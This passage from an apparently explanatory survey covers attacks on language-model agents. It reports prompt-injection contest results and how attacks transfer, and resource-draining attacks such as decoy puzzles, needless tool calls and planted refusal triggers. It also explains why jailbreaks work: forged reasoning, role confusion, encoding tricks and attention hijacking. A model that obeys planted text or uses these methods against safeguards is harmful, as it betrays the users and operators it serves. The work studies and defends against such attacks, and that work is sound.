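After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 contest models and two others. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model. Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest, was much less vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, its predecessor, with 16% of the attacks working.

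Attacks transferred well from more resistant models to less resistant ones, but rarely the other way. The 44 attacks in the collection that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2025 competition showed the same pattern. An attacker who wants one text that works on many products would therefore do best to develop it on the most resistant model available.

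This also affects which attacks an assessor can usefully borrow. Gray Swan has published 95 attacks from the contest. All of them worked on Qwen, but none worked on the closed models. The shop's assistant runs on a closed model, so it would probably pass a test made from these attacks, and the shop would learn almost nothing. Gray Swan offers evaluation on the full collection on request.

Some attacks worked in a new scenario with only a few words changed. The 63 attacks in the most successful family told the agent it was inside a simulation and showed it a fake control panel for the simulation. A single participant wrote all of them, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Other families imitated official documents that claimed to replace the agent's normal rules, or began with harmless material such as a job application.

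Dziemian and colleagues also used language models to sort every attempt by strategy. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, compared with an average of 3.2%. Threats and promises of reward succeeded 4.0% of the time. These small differences suggest that an attack's success depends more on how well the attacker adapts it to the scenario than on the general strategy, though the sorting is rough and some people used one strategy repeatedly.

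The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the contest, similarly argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that tests have to keep changing because real attackers adapt to particular targets and defences. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were easier to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details than agents built on leading American models.

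### Results for newer models

Gray Swan built a new benchmark from a later round, in the first quarter of 2026. It has 28 new scenarios, all involving harm that is hard to undo, such as stealing private data, deleting files or moving money. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, the report that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

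| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt on Sol had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in 15 would be

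$$1-(1-0.031)^{15} \approx 38\%$$

The measured figure is only 20%, which suggests that the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. An attacker who keeps failing may have picked a task on which attacks against this model rarely succeed, and would do better to try another.

The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed these results. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he still holds that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

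The ranking warrants caution because Anthropic ran the test itself, using attacks that people had written against other models. Gray Swan also gives participating developers the attacks on their own models, and at least one other company, Reflection, took some of its prompt-injection training tasks from Gray Swan, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A good score may therefore partly reflect familiarity with this kind of attack. However, the comparison was harder on the Claude models in one respect, because they ran without extra safeguards while competitors' public services may have had some.

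OpenAI's own tests ranked its three models in the opposite order from Anthropic's table, with Luna the most resistant instead of the least. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The two companies used different attacks and scenarios, so both orders could be right, but one table isn't enough for a buyer to choose between these models. Direct attacks on Sol, written by OpenAI's attacking model GPT-Red, succeeded far less often than indirect ones, only about 0.05% of the time.

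Fixed collections of attacks tend to make newer models look more robust than they are, so Anthropic also used attackers that learn from their results. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended reasoning and had no extra safeguards.

| Model | Writing code | Operating a screen | Using a browser |
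|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |

Mythos 5 looks very safe when it writes code but very unsafe when it uses a browser. Evidently, testing a model as one kind of agent reveals little about how safe it is as another.

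The bracketed figures can give a different impression from the percentages. In the coding test, only 0.56% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. When the same model operated a screen, about 15 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. The browser test allowed only ten attempts per scenario, so its bracketed figures aren't comparable with the others.

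The coding results may also favour the newest models, because Gray Swan's attacking program was trained on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models. Anthropic then used it on the new ones. An attacker trained against Claude Opus 5 itself might have done better. When Anthropic published the system card, it was still setting up a public contest for people to attack that model directly.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

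All the rates above come from simulated workplaces. Real-world evidence is more limited, and it is easy to overstate because "attack" can mean a researcher's demonstration on a real product, hostile text that someone finds online, or an actual loss.

Researchers have demonstrated these attacks many times. Greshake and colleagues planted instructions for Bing's chatbot in 2023, and Dziemian and colleagues list later demonstrations on products in use, many by the security researcher who writes as wunderwuzzi. A demonstration on a live product is stronger evidence than a simulation because the attack has to get past any protections the company has installed, but it doesn't show that criminals have used the method.

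Google and Forcepoint found hidden instructions on public web pages, which shows that some people are trying to manipulate agents. But a page with instructions for a complete PayPal transaction shows only that its author hoped an agent would pay, not that any agent did. To confirm a loss, someone would have to find an agent that read the page and a record of the payment it made, and establish that its owner hadn't authorised the payment.

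The shortage of confirmed losses is weak evidence of safety. If an attack works as it did in Gray Swan's second competition, the victim sees a normal reply and has nothing to report. A company that investigates a strange refund may blame a software fault or a dishonest employee unless it has kept the text the agent read. The dealership's chatbot became known because the pranksters wanted people to see what they had done, whereas a thief would want to hide it.

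Willison (2026) describes a public experiment that came closer to real conditions, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules against revealing passwords, running code or changing its own files in response to an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none obtained the secret. The challenge cost Irarrázaval $500 in model fees, and Google suspended his account because so many emails were arriving.

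The 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence if the attempts had been independent and equally good, but they were neither, since many people probably tried the same few ideas. The task was also narrower than most in the competitions. The assistant had to protect one known secret, and its instructions identified the danger. The shop's assistant has a harder job, because it has to pay refunds based on emails from strangers and can't simply refuse to act on them.

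## Forcing endless output or an early stop

A chatbot's model writes one token after another until it produces the end-of-sequence token, and the surrounding software then stops running it. In a plain chatbot, this token is the model's only control signal, because the software displays everything else as text. An attacker who can make the token very unlikely can keep the reply going, and one who can make it almost certain at the start can prevent any reply.

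### Replies that don't end

To keep Llama 2 7B chat from ending its output, Geiping and colleagues searched for 64 tokens that would make it write "Hello There" 24 times. This target worked best, and it was simpler than directly lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token. The repetition pushed the model out of its usual chat format, and it then kept producing gibberish without stopping, perhaps because gibberish never reaches a point where an answer would be complete.

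Ordinary replies averaged 128 tokens, and the longest of 50 had 178. Under attack the average was 6,019, or 14,613 when the software always took the most probable token instead of sampling. Providers usually charge by the token, so the average attacked reply costs about 47 times as much to write as an ordinary one. A cap of 512 tokens per reply would leave a ratio of four:

$$\frac{6019}{128} \approx 47 \qquad\qquad \frac{512}{128} = 4$$

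None of the ordinary replies would have reached this 512-token cap, and the researchers say that a sensible implementation would have had a stricter limit. But the cap doesn't limit the number of replies, so an attacker can waste as many tokens as before by sending 12 messages instead of one. The cap also cuts off honest users who need long answers. That limit is less than 400 words of English, which is enough for an email about a late parcel but not for a report.

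### Replies that stop at once

Geiping and colleagues needed only 16 tokens to make a model stop early. They drew random contexts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and searched for text that would make the model produce its end-of-sequence token next, whatever context came before. They found one such text using only ASCII tokens and another with no letters.

The researchers suggest that an attacker could use such a text to interrupt an agent's work, as a hostile reviewer might do to the online shop's assistant. Someone could also use it to halt an agent that its operators no longer control, though the researchers offer this only as a theoretical possibility.

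In both cases the effect depends on the software around the model. The end-of-sequence token ends only one piece of output, so a program that runs an agent may call the model again. If the attack text is still in the context window, the next call will probably stop early too. The method has other weaknesses as an emergency brake: somebody has to get the runaway agent to read the text, finding the text requires the model's weights, and further training might make it useless.

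A developer could instead train a secret stop string into the model. Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *where are the token level llm kill switches*, thought this would take few resources and that ordinary further training would not easily remove the string from open models. They also warned that if the string leaked, malware writers could put it in their files to stop models from analysing them.

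Frichette's *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* describes a test string that Anthropic published so developers could check how their software handled a refusal. Any text containing the string made Claude stop without an explanation, and the string later appeared in malware. According to *[Deprecated] Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String*, once the string was in a conversation, the conversation kept failing until someone removed the string or started a new session.

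*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a self-published post, reports that someone put the string on a Wikipedia talk page that a Claude agent visited on a schedule, and that each visit ended the agent's session. The post is the only evidence for this incident. Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026. A stop signal seems safe only if it stays secret or the software accepts it from the operator alone.

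### Making a model think too long

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. The operator pays for these tokens, but the user often can't see them, so an attacker can raise the bill without making the answer worse.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) lengthened models' reasoning by hiding a decoy puzzle in text that a model would read while answering a question. Puzzles with many small steps that the model could check and redo worked best. Sudoku took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens across three models, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the experiments used Markov decision processes, which are exercises in calculating the long-term value of a series of choices.

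GCG doesn't work here because it needs a fixed target text, and this attack can succeed with any long chain of reasoning. For their strongest attacks, Kumar and colleagues had a language model write variations on the puzzles that had produced the most reasoning, measured how much reasoning the new ones produced, and repeated the process. The planted text also has to give the model a reason to solve the puzzle while leaving almost no trace of the puzzle in the answer.

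The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per question with one general-purpose puzzle that could go on any page. FreshQA provides long web articles as context, and SQuAD provides short passages.

| Model | FreshQA, normal | FreshQA, attacked | SQuAD, normal | SQuAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 160 | 7,440 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 160 | 6,120 |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 150 | 2,940 |
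| Mistral's reasoning model | 1,050 | 3,600 | 260 | 3,490 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 220 | 4,450 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 140 | 2,870 |

Accuracy on FreshQA changed by at most five percentage points for any of these models, and for two of them it rose.

The paper's most striking figure is a 46-fold increase in reasoning tokens, for o1 on SQuAD. On FreshQA the increase was only 13-fold, although o1 spent nearly the same number of tokens on the puzzle. The ratio was higher on SQuAD because its questions needed very little reasoning to begin with. The number of extra tokens is therefore a more useful guide to cost than the ratio. At the $10 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5, the attack raises the cost of reasoning about a FreshQA question from 0.6 to 3.6 cents. If the shop's assistant ran on GPT-5 and read a poisoned review for each of 10,000 replies, the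 shop would pay about $300 extra.

A puzzle tailored to the page can make a model use more reasoning tokens than the general attack does. The best tailored puzzles drove GPT-5 to about 15,500, although traces of the puzzle then showed in some answers. Newer models were no more resistant than older ones. Under the general attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 tokens, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7.

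Kumar and colleagues also attacked three coding agents through the files they read. Skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task, worked best:

| Agent | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 186 | 795 | 4.3× |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 225 | 622 | 2.8× |
| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7× |

The programs they wrote still passed every test. For Codex and Claude Code, the table understates the waste because these agents also wrote extra files to work on the puzzle. Claude Code's output tokens rose from 2,495 to 10,545.

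Other attacks use different triggers or targets. *CODE* (2026) plants mutually contradictory documents in the collection a model searches. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) puts text where a robot's camera will see it, and finds that arbitrary text doesn't reliably slow the robot down. *From Shield to Target* (2026) attacks guardrails, the separate models that check what an agent reads and does.

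The 512-token cap that suited the plain chatbot would be too low here. GPT-5 averaged 560 reasoning tokens per FreshQA question even without an attack, so the cap would often cut it off before it answered, and the user might pay for an empty reply. A higher cap limits the loss, but an attacked model may still reach it before it gets to the question.

Some providers let the operator choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing this setting on the user's question alone, so that hostile text in a retrieved page cannot raise it. The setting may then be too low for honest users whose short questions need a lot of reasoning.

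### Needless tool calls

An agent produces many outputs, so limiting the length of each one doesn't limit the total. With a cap of *M* tokens per output, an agent that produces *n* outputs can still write *nM* tokens.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploited this with a malicious tool server. The server did the job the user wanted but held back the result until the agent had called it several times, each time with a long, pointless list in the request. A search program refined the server's wording. The researchers tested six models on 464 simple tasks from two benchmarks, with a cap of 16,384 tokens per output.

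The attack raised Mistral Large's output from 87 tokens per task to 57,255 on one benchmark, a 658-fold increase, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 260 to 81,830 on the other. Llama still completed the task while producing the long chain of calls 96.2% of the time, compared with a normal completion rate of 98.1%. The gap was larger for some models, such as Qwen-3-32B, which normally completed 94.6% of the tasks but did so with the long chain of calls only 80.5% of the time under attack. The attack also slowed an unrelated job on the same machines to about half its usual speed.

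These experiments used a simulated agent and tasks that should have needed only one tool, so the baseline was very low. More realistic tests give smaller ratios. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called Clawdrain, which made a production-like agent use six to seven times the normal number of tokens.

Zhang and colleagues themselves studied the cost of reading. An agent usually keeps earlier tool results in its context window, and the provider charges for them again at every call. If the starting text has *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T*, then *N* calls to the model process a total of

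$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

input tokens. With *P* and *T* both at 1,000, ten calls process 55,000 tokens and twenty process 210,000. Providers often give a discount on repeated text, but the total still grows much faster than the number of calls.

The researchers built tools that returned padded results along with a request for another call. Of 69 attacked sessions, 51 cost more than 10 cents at list prices, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost 2.5 cents. The researchers also report a 14,293-fold increase in their abstract, but that compares all the input in a session with the input to its first call. This ratio is a poor measure of cost because the sessions began with a user message of 2 to 10 tokens.

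### Planted text that triggers refusals

An attacker can also stop a model from answering by triggering its refusal of harmful requests. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted dangerous requests in the document collections of question-answering systems. When a user asked a harmless question, the system retrieved the planted text along with genuine documents, and the model refused to answer.

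In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker knows the question in advance and plants one text for it among millions of others. GPT-4 then failed to answer 79% of the questions in one collection, HotpotQA, and about 25% in each of two others. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 97%, 69% and 58%. The HotpotQA result may overstate the attack's effectiveness. The system couldn't answer 43% of those questions even without planted text, and although the researchers left these out, many of the rest may have been borderline. Retrieving more documents made the attack somewhat more effective.

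All eight models in the study are now old, and the rate on newer ones could be quite different. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) likewise found that harmful text among retrieved documents made models refuse harmless questions, though how much depended on how developers had aligned them. This could happen without an attacker, since a medical or chemical library may well contain passages that set off a refusal.

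### Choosing limits

Each attack needs a different limit, and each limit gets in the way of some legitimate work:

| Attack | What limits the damage | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Endless reply | A cap on tokens per reply | The end of a long answer |
| Long reasoning | A low effort setting, with a cap well above normal use | Quality on hard questions |
| Needless tool calls | A budget for the whole task | Long tasks that run out of budget |
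| Forced stop or refusal | A retry without the outside text | Whatever that text would have added |

Resource limits can't prevent a forced stop or a refusal, because these use hardly any resources. The operator should still limit retries, because a program that keeps trying until it gets an answer would use a lot of resources.

For agents, Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off by combining limits on the size of the input, its growth from call to call, the number of tool calls and the money spent. Applied to recordings of 41 attacks, the combination stopped every one, even at its loosest settings. The growth limit contributed most, and at its middle setting only 2 of 1,050 ordinary tasks triggered it. The attackers in those recordings didn't know the limits. The researchers also constructed seven sessions, most designed to stay under the growth limit, and the most expensive cost 10.5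 cents before another limit stopped it.

In one test, a fixed limit of five tool calls in a row interrupted all 60 legitimate jobs of 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers applied the limit only to sessions whose input was growing suspiciously, it interrupted none of them.

Fixed spending limits caused similar trouble. With a ceiling of 10 cents, an agent running on Mistral Small 4 completed 13 of 24 long tasks. It completed 22 when the software raised the ceiling to 13 and then 16 cents as the agent reached milestones, and the average cost rose only from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. The software has to verify the milestones itself, since a coerced model or a malicious tool could falsely report progress. Verification is easy if a task has checkable steps, but much harder for open-ended research.

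Deleting old tool results also saves money, but it can make agents fail at tasks that depend on those results. Agents succeeded in only 2 of 12 such cases after deletion, compared with 10 or 11 when ordinary software replaced the results with short summaries of the facts.

The shop's assistant has short, predictable jobs, so it can work within tight limits on each email: a few hundred words per reply, a handful of tool calls and a small budget. The shop should also limit how many emails each customer can send in an hour. If it relied only on a single daily budget for the whole service, an attacker could use that up early in the morning and leave every other customer without an answer until the next day.

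## Why models obey coercive text

The shop can cap its assistant's spending without knowing why a hostile review makes the assistant waste money. But a developer who wants the model to ignore the review needs to know what the attack exploits, because otherwise each fix will stop only attacks they have already seen. Researchers have looked for the cause in how developers train models, in the wording of successful attacks, and in the numbers a model computes as it reads. They have found several partial explanations, some much better tested than others.

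### Two ways safety training can fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offered two explanations of jailbreaks that researchers still use. One, called competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a message that puts these goals in conflict.

One attack asked for a forbidden answer and told the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. Instruction training rewards a model for following such a harmless-looking order. Once the phrase is in the reply, pretraining makes a refusal unlikely, because writers who have just agreed to something rarely refuse it in the next sentence. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the forbidden answers. Another attack set style rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. When the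 rules were reversed, the attack failed on every request in the test.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have skills that it never learned to use safely. For example, large models learn to read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Safety training probably included no Base64 requests, so the models had no practice in refusing them. The Base64 attack worked best when both the request and the answer were encoded, but encoding the request mattered more.

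Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 the researchers adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. The experiments with altered messages are better evidence for the explanations than this success rate because they show which part of a message changed the result, though they don't show what happened inside the model.

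The two categories are also so broad that almost any jailbreak can be fitted into one of them after the fact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation more rigorously. It combines techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that the combination lies outside the model's safety training.

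Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models would not solve the problem. More computing doesn't remove a conflict between the things training rewards, and a more capable model has more skills for safety training to cover. The prediction has only partly held up. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed the numbers test as the small one did, but the newest commercial models follow injected instructions far less often than earlier ones.

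### Strategies that the search rediscovered

The attack texts that Geiping and colleagues studied came from a program that does nothing but lower a loss. No person chose the words to sound persuasive. The researchers nevertheless recognised several strategies in them, some of which human attackers had already found by hand:

| Strategy | What appears in the attack text | Why it may work | Closest explanation in Wei and colleagues |
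|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating code | Brackets and pieces of programming or typesetting commands | The model completes a program, and the rules of conversation no longer apply | Either |
| Switching language | German, Russian or Chinese words among English ones | Safety training may not carry over fully to other languages | Mismatched generalisation |
| Confusing who is speaking | Near-copies of role tags, and brackets left open | The model treats part of the message as someone else's text | Neither fits well |
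| Calls to action | Orders to write, repeat or say yes | Training rewards the model for following instructions | Competing objectives |
| Appeals to authority | Invented people who ask or offer something | Training included too few examples of persuasion | Mismatched generalisation |
| Glitch tokens | Vocabulary entries that were rare in training | The model never learned how to handle them | Mismatched generalisation, loosely |

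Geiping and colleagues connect only some of these to the earlier paper, so the last column is partly inferred from the definitions.

Imitating code was the most widespread strategy. A chat model has learned not to swear at its user, but if it treats the message as a program that defines a swear word and then prints it, it outputs the word. This is hard to prevent because developers want the same model to converse politely and complete code accurately.

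The evidence on language is less clear. Earlier jailbreaks used languages with little training text, where the gap in safety training should be widest. The search instead selected words from fairly well-represented languages, possibly only because those languages supply more of the vocabulary.

The appeals to authority appeared mainly in the attacks on the car dealer's chatbot. Geiping and colleagues compare these appeals with human persuasion, but a name followed by a verb of speaking may just be a common way to introduce an offer in the training data. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

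People easily see patterns in gibberish, so a better way to test whether an attack needs a strategy is to remove it. Without code tokens, extracting the system prompt was harder but still possible. Attacks without any letters also worked, even though they couldn't contain foreign words, orders or names. Code therefore helps an attack but isn't necessary, and the same is true of the strategies that need words. The researchers didn't remove all the strategies at once, so an attack may still need at least one of them.

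### Glitch tokens

The researchers also counted which tokens appeared most often across all their attacks. For Llama 2 7B chat, the list included brackets and other punctuation, a fragment of the model's own role tags, and odd strings called glitch tokens, such as "Mediabestanden" and "oreferrer".

Glitch tokens arise because developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from a different collection of text. The program that builds it gives frequent strings their own tokens, so the model has fewer tokens to process. If the collection contains thousands of near-identical web pages, a string from their boilerplate can get its own token even if it hardly appears anywhere else. That token then seldom or never appears in the training text, so its embedding stays close to its arbitrary starting values, and the model's response to it can be erratic. Researchers first noticed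 such tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3, where they triggered bizarre replies until OpenAI patched the worst ones.

Developers can find and remove vocabulary entries that barely occur in the training data, or build the vocabulary from better text. Geiping and colleagues regard glitch tokens as purely a failure of oversight, since nobody needs an efficient way to store web boilerplate.

An audit would leave the other causes in place. The five glitch tokens the researchers list for Llama 2 all consist of letters, so none can appear in an attack made only of punctuation, digits and symbols. Such an attack still forced the model to write the random digits every time. It is also unclear how much glitch tokens contribute when they do appear. A high count shows that the search kept selecting them, but a search that excluded them would be a better test.

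### Mistaking who is speaking

Geiping and colleagues noticed that some replies began with the unwanted text, closed a bracket the attack had left open, and then returned to normal. The model seemed to be finishing the user's message instead of answering it. Ye and colleagues found a way to measure this kind of role confusion.

As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer of its calculation. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to read a token's role from its activations. Ordinary conversations would have made poor training material, because users' text differs from the model's in style as well as in its tags. The researchers instead took 250 passages from web pages and wrapped each one in five different tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same in all five versions, so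 the probe could only learn what the tags did to the activations. For a token with activations *h*, the probe gives each role *r* a probability:

$$\text{score}_r = P(r \mid h)$$

The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning, while the user's text averaged 3%. Without any tags, text in the style of reasoning still scored 83%. When the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's, that text scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

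The result without tags is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe must divide its probability among the roles it was trained on and has no option for "none of these". The last result is stronger evidence because the correct role was one of the options. It also held across 200 conversations and four open models, where users' messages kept user scores of 76% to 88% after the researchers tagged them as tool output, and their tool-output scores never passed 20%.

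Ye and colleagues then tested an attack that adds a passage to the request, written to imitate the model's own reasoning and concluding that the request is allowed. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time on 313 harmful requests, across six models that had almost always refused before. Absurd reasons for allowing the request, such as the user owning a lucky coin, worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models were not assessing the argument.

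The attack's success depended heavily on the style of the forged passages. When another model rewrote them in ordinary prose but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Changing only the pronouns left it at 58%, replacing one characteristic phrase cut it to 42%, and turning the clipped notes into full sentences cut it to 26%. Rewriting the passages in ordinary prose also lowered their probe scores. The forged passages had an average reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning, and the rewritten ones averaged much less.

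The more familiar danger is a command hidden in a web page. To test this, the researchers wrote one command to send out a secret file and placed it in 212 different frames, some of which explicitly labeled the text as coming from the user. They hid the framed commands in Wikipedia pages and ran 1,000 trials with an agent built on gpt-oss-20b. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command had the lowest user scores and 70% of the time when it had the highest.

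Frames that name the user might simply be better attacks, whatever happens inside the model. Ye and colleagues checked this with a logistic regression that allowed for the role each frame claimed. The coefficient for the user score was 6.01, so a score ten percentage points higher goes with odds of success about 1.8 times as high:

$$e^{6.01 \times 0.1} \approx 1.8$$

The evidence that style affects an attack's success is causal, because the researchers changed the style and tried to keep everything else the same. The evidence that the model's activations explain this effect is weaker, because they measured the activations but did not alter them. The wording could have changed the probe's score and the model's behaviour separately. A stricter experiment would shift the activations towards one role or another without changing the text. The agent trials also used only one fairly small model.

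Role confusion may also explain why models often ignore the rule that system prompts outrank users' messages. In gpt-oss-20b, a text's system score depended mainly on its position. Untagged text at the start of the context window scored close to 100%, while a correctly tagged system prompt inserted 100 tokens later scored about 5%. Across 160 pairs of conflicting instructions, the balance between system and user scores was a better predictor than text length of whether the model would follow the user's instruction, though it was far from perfect.

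Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections by recognising familiar attacks, not by tracking where text came from. Plain fake commands mostly fail while forged reasoning succeeds, which fits this conclusion. The conclusion also suggests that training a model to rank instructions by source will work only as well as the model can tell the sources apart. At the online shop, the model might therefore give a sentence in a review the same authority as a customer's request because it reads like one, even though the software has correctly tagged it as tool output.

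### Refusal and attention inside the model

Role confusion does little to explain attacks whose text doesn't sound like any speaker. To understand these attacks, researchers have studied how a model produces a refusal and how optimised text prevents it.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. If $\hat r$ is that direction, scaled to length one, the researchers could erase it from any activation $x$ by subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along it:

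$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Removing the direction from 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters made them refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse even harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

This evidence is causal, since the researchers changed the activations without changing the request, and the behaviour changed. It doesn't settle what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent harm or danger instead of refusal itself.

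The researchers have less evidence for their account of how attack text works, which comes from one small model and a single attack text. They added the text to 128 harmful requests on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. The refusal direction almost disappeared from the activations, whereas random text of the same length left it strong. They also examined the attention heads, the parts of the model that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. The eight heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the harmful request to the attack text. The researchers only observed these changes, and they present the findings as preliminary.

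Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested the cause directly by blocking the model's attention from the attack text to the role tags that open its reply. They did this for 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and nearly all of them then failed. Blocking attention to other parts of the text made much less difference. In the reverse experiment, they copied the attention results at those tags from successful attacks into failed ones on the same requests, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

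To measure how strongly an attack text dominates, they used the fact that attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens. If $Y$ is the total at the last token before the reply and $Y_A$ is the part that comes from the attack text, the attack text's share is

$$D_A = \frac{Y_A \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG text had more than 1.5 times the share of other additions to the request, including a handwritten jailbreak, while the request's own share fell almost to zero. In effect, the model starts its reply with little information from the harmful request that should have triggered a refusal. Since the handwritten jailbreak did not dominate in this way, this explanation probably doesn't apply to attacks written in ordinary sentences.

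Attack texts with larger shares also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 texts (on a scale from −1 to 1). A further experiment gives some support to the idea that dominance makes a text universal, which a correlation alone can't establish. When the researchers changed the search to favour attention to the attack text, the average text it found for Gemma 2 worked on 21% of requests instead of 11%. The new search may also have changed the texts in other ways.

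Weakening the strongest 1% of the attention signals from the user's text to the role tags cut the success rate of a set of GCG attacks from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on ordinary tests fell by about two percentage points at most. The drop in attack success confirms that the mechanism matters in all three models, but it is weaker evidence that the defence is secure, because the search produced those attacks without the defence in place.

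The last tokens before the reply may be so important because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, a finding Ben-Tov and colleagues take from a 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues. Some causal evidence supports this finding, since an attacker who can start the model's reply with agreeable words often gets the rest of the forbidden answer. But GCG text does more than produce an agreeable opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the attack text's path to the role tags, most of the attacks failed even though the researchers had supplied the opening themselves.

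*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks activations into features and finds that certain tokens in an attack text have an unusually large effect on the features tied to refusal. Ball and Hasrati linked how far an attack shifts a model away from refusal to how well the attack transfers between models. They also ran experiments that used this link to design stronger attacks.

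Arditi and colleagues cite an earlier study with an apparently contradictory finding: attack text left the model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. Both findings could be right if a model represents harm and refusal separately, because an attack could then stop the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. All of this work needs access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't check whether the largest closed models work the same way.

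### How much an attacker can force

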